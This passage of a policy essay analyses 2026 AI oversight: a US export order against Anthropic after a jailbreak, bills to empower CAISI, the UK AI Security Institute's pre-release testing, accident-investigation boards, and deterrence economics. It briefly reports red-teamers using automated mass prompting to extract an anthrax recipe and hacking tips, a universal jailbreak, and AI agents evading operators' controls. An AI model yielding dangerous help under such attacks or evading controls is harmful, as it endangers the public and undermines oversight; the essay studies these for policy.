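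Anthropic may not even be exporting anything when a foreigner uses its model. The user types a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's source code or its weights (the numbers set during training). Mayer Brown cites three opinions the bureau issued between 2009 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that authority.

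Commerce could answer that a user can extract much of a model's ability without seeing the weights. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. According to the Harvard essay, this argument would probably fail. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States do not cover software in machine-readable form, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

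One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may have spared the department from defending its theory in court. Officials may still find the theory useful for threatening another developer, but a developer willing to litigate could have a good chance of defeating it.

### Power without published reasons

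Other critics focused on how the government had reached its decision. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve sets of questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order, and what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back.

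Just Security noted that nobody had explained why the order applied only to Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was targeting it again. The government may have both wanted to punish Anthropic and feared the jailbreak, and the public evidence does not show how much each motive mattered.

The need for secrecy justifies some of the government's silence. It may explain why Commerce did not describe the jailbreak, though the four members offered to hear the details in a classified session. It does not explain why the government published no general standard for judging the next model. Even after the partial release, Axios could not establish how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. Outsiders know the order changed what Anthropic did for 18 days but cannot tell whether the models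 that returned were any safer.

The shutdown also deprived allied countries of a tool for cyber defence. Anthropic had first offered Mythos to selected partners so that they could secure important software. An agency with more technical knowledge, or one that listened to CAISI, might have found a narrower remedy, such as a deadline for fixing the safeguards, or it might have concluded that a shutdown was necessary.

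Supporters of the authority view can reply that the problem was the law Commerce used, which Congress had not written for this purpose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, issues its orders under a statute written for nuclear safety. Commerce had to treat a concern about a model's safeguards as an export issue, which limited what it could order. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Americans could have kept using a model whose safeguards the government believed had failed.

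This is a good argument for a purpose-built power, but it also implies that authority needs expert support. A statute that requires technical reasons is of little use to an agency with no one to provide them.

### Plans that would mainly add resources

In June 2026, a House committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill to establish CAISI in statute. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had also signed the letter to Lutnick. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress had allowed for 2026. Obernolte called that sum insufficient. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and remove the bill's cap on the number of technical experts, but withdrew both. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that capped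 such bills at $20 million at the time.

The bill would give CAISI a more secure existence and a little more money, but no power over developers. Instead, it would commission a study of whether CAISI needs more authority and whether it should leave its parent institute. The committee voted unanimously while both of Anthropic's models were still offline.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger centre, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The set-up money would help pay for a computing facility secure enough to hold the weights of frontier models, which some tests require. The plan's only step towards new powers, such as subpoenas or a right of access to models, is for the White House to look for gaps in existing law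 and report to Congress.

The plan would, however, make the centre's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. That would have addressed a weakness exposed in June, when the government already had a way to stop Anthropic but no rule required the officials who used it to hear from the people who had tested the model.

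### Plans that would add powers

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would authorize $100 million for CAISI and move it out of its parent institute but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would also license and oversee the private organizations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. CAISI would therefore gain real power over auditors but not over developers.

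The campaign group ControlAI would go furthest. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, into an independent agency led by commissioners from both parties, like the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would need a licence from the agency to train any model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Large data centres and developers who build applications on a licensed model would also need licences. A board of experts could order a dangerous model shut down, and fees from the companies could pay for the agency.

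Two bills in Congress would give some similar powers to other parts of government. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI systems slowed or shut down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have covered the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which began in an OpenAI test of an unreleased model.

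The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The value of this power would depend on staffing, since an agency with too few reviewers might not finish in time.

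### What became of the plans

Congress had enacted none of these bills by the end of November 2026. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act had split it into 11 bills, and none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. On 24 November he still hoped to pass the legislation, with $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, before the new Congress met on 3 January (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026).

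The draft's safety rules had become a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of auditing, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee. The American AI Security Act, introduced only on 10 November, had gone to two committees.

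The November elections improved the prospects for binding rules, but perhaps not by enough. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives would have to join them.

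CAISI gained a new name but no new powers. After Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It helped write ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls, but these are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In November, Associated Press reported that the centre still had $10 million a year and that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would suppress unwelcome findings, while others hoped that a closer connection would bring the centre more influence and money.

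### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would examine these arrangements, and an independent committee of its board would oversee the team and the auditor. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

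The Accord gives no government body a new power. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) found no formal means of enforcement. By 8 November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. It had set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, due to report on AI's risks and opportunities early in 2027.

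Courts might eventually give the promises some force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments can shape what people come to regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A person harmed by an AI system might then argue that its developer was careless because it lacked the controls its competitors had promised. A company that ignores the Accord faces more immediate pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the commission to compel their executives to testify and hand over documents.

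## The case that bodies without powers still change conduct

A regulator exists to change what firms do. If a developer repairs a dangerous flaw because a government scientist showed it how the flaw worked, the public is as safe as if an official had ordered the repair. The repair may also come sooner, without months of hearings and appeals. The conduct view therefore gives no credit for staff or powers that don't change what firms do.

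A lack of powers may even help. A firm that expects a fine has reason to show officials as little as possible and to have lawyers check every answer. A firm has less reason to hide a half-finished safeguard from a tester who can only point out what is wrong with it.

A body without powers can change a firm's conduct in four ways. The firm may want the body's test results for its own use. Publishing the results may help or harm the firm's reputation. A minister or agency with powers may act on the body's advice. And the firm may cooperate so that legislators see no need for a law. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried or benefited from all four.

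### The institute in 2026

The institute is a research organization inside the British government. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In April, a minister had described the institute's role as building evidence about AI risks to inform government decisions, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute "is not a regulator".

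The AI Security Institute has 100 or more technical staff. It also employs policy, operations and strategy teams but gives no total headcount, so press reports of "roughly 100 employees" are probably counting only the technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, nearly twice its existing annual funding of £66 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

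By March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers (DSIT, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that these agreements rest on goodwill and that only new legislation could change that.

### Tests that firms want

The institute does much of its work with developers in private. A developer gives it access to a model before release, and the institute's red team, whose members act as attackers, tries to get dangerous help from the model. The team tells the developer what worked, and the developer changes its safeguards. The developer benefits because a flaw is cheaper to fix before criminals find it, and because some of the institute's staff come from intelligence agencies and may know of threats that the company doesn't.

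The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four testers trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe and a list of materials and equipment. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said companies try to fix the problems it finds and report back.

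Developers have confirmed some of these repairs. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI fixed the system in response to some reports and retrained the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests in response to others. In the same month, Anthropic wrote that it had restructured its safeguards because British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on many kinds of harmful request.

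These accounts are good evidence that firms act on findings they are free to ignore, but poor evidence of how often they do. A company can publicize the findings it acted on and omit the rest, so a list of repairs does not show what share of the institute's findings led to a change. It also does not show whether the company's own testers would soon have found the same flaws. Both companies described changes to safeguards, and neither reported delaying or canceling a release because of the institute's findings.

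The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits the institute's findings with helping companies decide how to deploy their models. But the government funds the institute it is praising. The institute could provide better evidence by publishing, after a safe delay, how many flaws it reported to each developer and when each flaw was fixed.

### Publicity

A public test result can reach people whose opinion matters to the developer, such as customers, investors and journalists. A good result helps the developer sell its model. A developer that expects a bad result has reason to fix the problem before the result is published.

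In April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, the institute was the only government organization outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because of its hacking abilities, so an independent assessment was useful to the company and to anyone defending a network.

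Publicity is less useful for punishing a firm. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that safeguards vary between models and that testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. Customers can't use that finding to avoid the weakest product unless they know which one it is. The New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, agreed not to name the chatbot that had given the anthrax recipe, because naming it might have helped an attacker. The institute also needs developers to give it access to their next models, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

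### Advice to people with powers

When a body has a minister's attention, its findings can become government policy. The body tests a model and explains the danger, and the minister or another agency then uses whatever powers they have. Transformer reports that the institute feeds its work into regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

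In late November 2026, the institute wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the institute to publish the letter, announced a new cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their research and asked developers to be open about risks.

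The letter was probably not the only reason Burnham changed his mind about AI, which he had treated as a peripheral issue when he took office in July. Attackers had just struck the Department for Work and Pensions, and one commentator in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credits both the attack and the letter.

So far the government has changed its conduct, but no developer is reported to have done so. Burnham could ask the companies to be transparent, but the Commons committee says British law lacks the power to restrict or halt deployment. Britain's testers have the prime minister's attention, but he has few legal means of stopping a frontier model. The US government, by contrast, had found a way to stop a model in June but gave its testers little say.

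### Cooperation to avoid a law

Firms may also accept voluntary testing to avoid legislation. When a government signals that it may legislate, developers cooperate because they expect that to be less burdensome than a licence or a mandatory inspection. Legislators then see less need to act. This depends on firms believing the threat, and until recently British ministers gave them little reason to. In April 2026, the government still held that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, in sectors such as medicine or finance.

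The threat of legislation grew that autumn. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever they were based. In November the Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

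No developer has said that it cooperates with the institute to avoid a law, and none has much reason to admit it. If that motive matters, part of the institute's influence comes from Parliament's power to legislate. Supporters of the conduct view can accept this, because they measure whether firms changed. But a government that wanted the same results would then need a legislature that looked willing to act, as well as the same number of testers.

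### Access refused

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a new version of its most capable model, to selected partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the institute. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as finding that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organizations had received Mythos 5.1.

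Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organizations, but Bloomberg reported that the company gave the institute no explanation. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

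On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official confirmed the report. The request fits the executive order of June 2026, which, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, provided for a voluntary preview for the US government before any other trusted partner.

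The administration reversed its decision in October, according to a Telegraph report of the 11th relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, which had been in use without British testing since 1 September, almost six weeks before the reversal.

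British ministers, rather than the institute's testers, seem to have recovered the access. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Telegraph credited lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, while Narayan credited a summit with King Charles where ministers and technology executives talked. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

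A legal right of access might not have solved the problem. The EU itself waited a long time for Mythos, and the model Anthropic shared with the EU's cybersecurity agency in September was the older Mythos 5. Neither testers nor a statute can guarantee that a firm's home government will cooperate.

But a legal right would at least have required the developer to explain itself. Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left the institute out. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee that a developer will act when it disagrees with the institute about a model's safety.

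### Accident investigators

AI testing is too new to show what bodies without enforcement powers can achieve over decades. Accident investigation has a much longer record, and Britain is already borrowing its approach for AI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the October 2026 budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

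The best-known investigator is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It has about 400 staff and has examined accidents in the air, at sea and on railways, roads and pipelines since 1967. It determines the probable cause of an accident and sends recommendations to whoever could prevent another, usually a regulator or a company. It cannot write safety rules, fine an airline or ground an aircraft.

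The board does have legal power to subpoena documents and witnesses, and its investigators can enter an accident site and examine the wreckage. This gives it one of the five powers in full and a limited form of inspection, so it has more legal power than the AI Security Institute. Its record shows what a body can achieve with a legal right of access but no power to punish.

It otherwise influences conduct much as the institute does. Manufacturers and airlines want to take part in its investigations so their engineers can learn early what went wrong. Its hearings and reports attract heavy press coverage. The law also requires the transportation secretary to respond formally to its recommendations within 90 days, so the department, which has the power to act, must at least explain any refusal.

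By the board's own count, recipients have accepted more than 80 percent of its more than 15,000 recommendations. The board decides whether a response is acceptable. It can close a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient has done what it asked or something the board considers as good, and it can grade a response as acceptable while the recipient is still working on the change. The percentage also counts every accepted recommendation equally, whether it called for a small revision to a training manual or a new safety system for every train in the country, and whether it was adopted in a month or after 20 years.

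The rate is still impressive for a body that can't order anyone to act. But some of the refusals had deadly consequences. In 1988, after a fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet, the board asked the Federal Aviation Administration to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in holds of that type. The agency declined in 1993 because of the cost. It required the equipment only after a fire in the same type of hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida in 1996, killing all 110 people on board.

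Railways took far longer. After a fatal head-on collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board began recommending systems that stop trains automatically. In 2008, a commuter train in California passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress passed a law requiring railways to install such systems, and they finished the work at the end of 2020. The board had recommended the systems for four decades, but most railways installed them only when a law obliged them to.

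The US Chemical Safety Board, which opened in 1998, copies the same design for chemical plants and refineries on a smaller scale, with a few dozen staff and about $14 million a year. Some companies have acted on its recommendations. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the board urged BP to commission an independent review of safety at its American refineries, and BP did so.

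The Chemical Safety Board has had more trouble persuading the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace regulator, to act. In 2006 the board recommended a national standard to prevent explosions of combustible dust. In 2008, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. The regulator began work on a standard the following year and dropped it from its agenda in 2017.

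President Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed abolishing the chemical board, but Congress kept funding it. His budget request for 2026 again proposed closing it, by the end of September 2026.

### When cooperation is expensive

Critics of the conduct view can point out that, in these cases, firms and regulators readily accept advice when they give up little by following it. A developer that patches a jailbreak loses a few days of engineering time and gets a better product. It would lose far more by cancelling a release, and the public record contains no clear case of a developer doing so because of the institute's findings. Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee heard that companies set different safety thresholds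 and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

The NTSB had a similar experience with Tesla. In 2016, a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, running on the company's Autopilot system, hit a lorry crossing the road. The following year the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five had replied by February 2020, but Tesla had not. In the meantime, another driver in Florida had died in a Tesla on Autopilot that hit a crossing lorry. In December 2023 Tesla, by then dealing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order recalls, recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention.

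The best reply is that a recommendation usually still has an effect after it is refused. Investigators had already worked out what had to change, and had put the refusals on record, when the disasters led the regulator to require fire equipment in cargo holds and Congress to require automatic braking. Without that work, officials might have chosen a worse remedy or taken longer to find one. Enforcement powers also fail in expensive cases, since a firm with a lot to lose will contest an order in court or ask politicians to intervene.

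These cases strongly support having expert bodies, but they give less support to relying on expert bodies alone, because in each one somebody else eventually used a legal power or had one available. Delay also matters more for AI. Aircraft and railway carriages stay in service for decades, so a recommendation adopted ten years late still protects passengers. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 within months, and a developer that ignores advice about one model for a year may have withdrawn that model before anyone can force a change.

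The Commons committee wants to keep the institute as a source of technical evidence and create a separate regulator with legal powers. The regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit deployment. Separating the two would preserve some of the trust between developers and testers, though developers might become more guarded if they knew a regulator would see everything the testers found. American law addresses a similar worry about accident investigators by barring NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

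## Can more staff make up for weaker powers?

Economists often use a simple model to describe how regulation deters a firm. The firm can save an amount c by breaking a rule. The regulator catches it with probability p and, if it does, makes it pay a penalty F. A firm that cares only about money complies if the penalty it expects is at least as large as the saving:

p × F ≥ c

More staff can read more filings and visit more sites, which raises p, the probability of catching an offender. Legal authority limits F, the penalty officials can impose. A firm responds only to the expected penalty, p × F, so a regulator with small fines may be able to make up for them by catching more offenders.

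### An invented example

Suppose a firm would save €10 million by skipping safety tests that the law requires, and a regulator with s staff catches it with probability p = 1 − e<sup>−s/50</sup>. The chance of detection is then zero with no staff, 55 percent with 40 and 96 percent with 160. Each new official raises it by less than the one before, because the first officials do the most obvious checks. The table shows the penalty the firm expects and how many staff the regulator would need to make compliance cheaper than skipping the tests.

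| Fine | No staff | 40 staff | 160 staff | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €8m | €0 | €4.4m | €7.7m | No number is enough |
| €15m | €0 | €8.3m | €14.4m | 55 |
| €30m | €0 | €16.5m | €28.8m | 21 |

If the fine is €15 million and the regulator has 40 staff, the firm expects to pay €8.3 million, which is less than it gains from the breach. The government can hire 120 more people, which raises the expected penalty to €14.4 million, or keep the staff at 40 and double the fine, which raises it to €16.5 million. Either change makes the breach unprofitable, so staff and powers are substitutes in this middle range.

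Extra staff become a poorer substitute for a larger fine as the fine falls towards the €10 million the firm would save by breaking the rules. With a fine of €11 million, the regulator needs 120 staff to deter the firm. Below €10 million, the firm gains from breaking the rules even if it is certain to be caught, so hiring more staff doesn't help. A regulator with no staff catches nobody, so it can't deter the firm with a fine of any size.

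Staff and powers are also complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. The 41st official adds about €133,000 to the expected penalty if the fine is €15 million, and twice that if it is €30 million. A government can therefore make up for some missing legal authority by hiring more staff, but each official will add more if it also strengthens the law.

### What the model leaves out

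The model assumes that a regulator penalizes every breach it finds. If officials let half the offenders go with a warning, the expected penalty with 160 staff and a €15 million fine drops to €7.2 million, and the breach becomes profitable again. The model also assumes that detection depends only on staff. But a right to enter a site or demand a document can also raise the chance of detection, so the model overestimates a body that has many experts and no right of access.

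Firms may also respond to more than the expected fine, p × F. In the model, a 10 percent chance of a €100 million fine deters as much as a certain fine of €10 million. The evidence on this conflicts. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, cites research in which the probability of punishment mattered more than its severity, and experiments in which severity mattered more.

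Other firms break rules without weighing the costs and benefits. In *Rational or Confused Polluters?*, the economist Sarah Stafford found that costs and benefits help to explain whether American firms comply with hazardous-waste law, but so does ignorance of complicated rules. A firm may deliberately send dangerous waste to an ordinary landfill, or its storage tank may leak by accident. She argued in Resources' *Where Things Stand with Hazardous Waste Regulation* that inspections and fines may do little about the leak. Firms also sometimes fix problems when they face no penalty. The model can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic repaired safeguards after British testers broke them, since the testers had no power to penalize them (F was zero).

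The model's largest omission is the power to halt operations. A fine can deter a firm from taking a risk even if the regulator collects it months after the breach, but a halt order has to come before the harm, so officials must both notice the danger and have the legal power to act on it in time. A larger staff can notice danger sooner, but it can't shorten any delay the law imposes. A hundred engineers who think a reactor is unsafe can't shut it down without the authority to do so. That authority doesn't help if the regulator learns of the danger only after the harm. Staff and powers are therefore much weaker substitutes for each other in stopping a disaster than in deterring a breach.

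### More inspections under the same rules

To measure what staff contribute, researchers need cases in which a government changed the amount of inspection but not the penalties. The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to roughly double the rate of inspection at a random half of 960 industrial plants. The regulator already had strong powers. It could order a plant to install pollution-control equipment, or close it by cutting off its water and electricity, typically for several weeks.

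In an earlier working paper with the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) gave fuller figures, some of which may have changed before publication. Between 2009 and 2011, the regulator assigned each plant in the treated group one to four additional routine visits a year. It rehired recently retired scientists, paired each with a serving engineer, and gave the teams a random list of plants every morning. According to the study's *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), the officials who decided whether to act on an inspection report did not know which group the plant belonged to.

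Plants in the treated group received an average of 3.24 visits a year, against 1.40 in the control group, and more than twice as many citations for breaking pollution limits. At the end of the study, independent teams, mainly from university engineering departments, measured the pollution. In the control group, 61 percent of readings were within the legal limit. The share in the treated group was only 3.6 percentage points higher, a difference significant at the 10 percent level but not at 5 percent. Average pollution did not fall significantly. Most of the improvement came from plants that would otherwise have been just over a limit.

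The regulator's penalties explain much of this disappointing result. The extra visits uncovered about twice as many plants over the limit but hardly any more of the worst offenders. In the first year, the regulator found readings more than five times the limit at 35 plants in the treated group and 33 in the control group. It mostly reserved harsh penalties for plants like these, and it already knew which they were. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* says that a plant picked at random would escape a penalty even if the regulator inspected it every day. In the model's terms, the experiment raised p mainly at plants for which F was close to zero.

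However, the experiment may understate what the extra inspectors could have done, because their visits were assigned at random. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections assigned by the regulator lead to three times as much pollution control as the same number assigned at random. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it depends on assumptions about how plants weigh the cost of cleaning up against the risk of a penalty. The random comparison doesn't need those assumptions, but it only measures the effect of extra inspections assigned at random.

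The regulator also had poor information even about the plants it visited. Inspectors had to judge a year's pollution from a couple of spot checks lasting about half an hour. Some plants must hire private auditors, and in a parallel experiment the researchers made these auditors more accountable to the regulator. By the working paper's estimates, this reduced pollution by 0.187 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, while the extra inspections reduced it by 0.105, which was not. At plants that received both changes, the gains largely disappeared, which the researchers found puzzling.

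Another option is to install monitors that continuously send readings to the regulator. But Indian pollution rules refer to in-person sampling, and the researchers doubt that the regulator could penalize a plant based on these readings unless the law were changed to authorize it.

Inspections appear to have achieved more in California. The state's workplace safety regulator chooses some firms in high-injury industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

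The study was only partly randomized, despite its title. The regulator drew the firms at random, but the researchers did not know the full list it had drawn them from, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on features such as industry and region. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip a firm that had been drawn. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) calls the design randomized, but the Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, classes it as nonexperimental and the evidence as moderate.

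The Department of Labor has the better argument about the study's design, but its reviewers still thought inspections probably caused at least part of the fall in injuries, because the two groups had similar injury records and trends beforehand. The size of the effect is less certain, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in injury rates runs from 2.1 to 17.7 percent. The true benefit could be small or nearly twice the central estimate.

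The Californian inspectors could also cite and fine the firms they visited. The study therefore measures the effect of visits by inspectors who can penalize firms, and visits by advisers without such powers might achieve less.

### The same rules with hardly any supervisors

A more extreme test comes from a regulator that lost nearly all its staff. In 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank responsible for savings and loan associations in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. These associations, known as thrifts, took deposits and lent mainly to people buying homes. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) uses the move as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that resembles a designed experiment.

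The office moved within months and offered its employees little help with relocation. According to a draft of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. In later years, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

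About 170 of these thrifts had federal charters and followed the same federal rules as their counterparts elsewhere, so comparing how the two groups changed after the move helps separate the effect of supervision from that of regulation. With controls for local economic conditions, the thrifts in the affected district increased risky property lending by an average of about 3.5 percent of assets more than the others did up to mid-1985. By the end of that year, the gap exceeded 7 percent of assets. They also grew 15 to 21 percent more than the others and relied more heavily on accounting devices that made their capital look stronger.

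At the beginning of 1986, the other districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent from the previous year, and the additional risk-taking stopped. But the shortage of supervisors had already done much of the damage. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 additional failures to it, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the federal deposit insurance fund. They call the method behind the failure count naive, so the cost estimate is rough too.

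The oil slump of the 1980s could also explain the increase in risk, since oil was important in Texas and Louisiana. To test this, the researchers compared thrifts in Arkansas and neighbouring Missouri, two states with little oil, and again found that risk rose where the supervisors had left. They also examined commercial banks in the affected district, which had different supervisors, and found no similar increase. These checks make it likely that the loss of supervisors caused the thrifts to take more risk.

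However, the study covers one district and one episode, and the shortage was not randomly assigned. The thrifts also had unusual opportunities and motives to gamble. Congress had recently allowed them to make riskier investments, many thrifts had little capital left to lose, and the government insured their deposits. In the model's terms, c was large, so the firms had a lot to gain from a lapse in supervision. A staff shortage might do less harm in a more stable industry.

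The shortage also weakened enforcement, not just detection. The people who left were supervisors, who judged the quality of loans and pressed thrifts' boards to correct problems. The examiners who checked the books were a separate group employed from Washington. Most of them stayed, although the move disrupted their work and the number of examinations fell by 28 percent. The law had not changed, but the district had lost the people who usually acted on the examiners' findings. The episode is strong evidence that regulators need staff to use their powers, but it does not show that staff can be effective without those powers.

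Studies of ordinary variation in supervision are less consistent. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser) compares similar banks that received different amounts of supervisory attention because of how they ranked by size in their districts. The banks that received more attention held safer loans and did not have lower growth or profits. But Kandrac and Schlusche cite work by Agarwal and colleagues (2014) that found no link between the number of examiners and how lenient regulators were.

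### Higher fines

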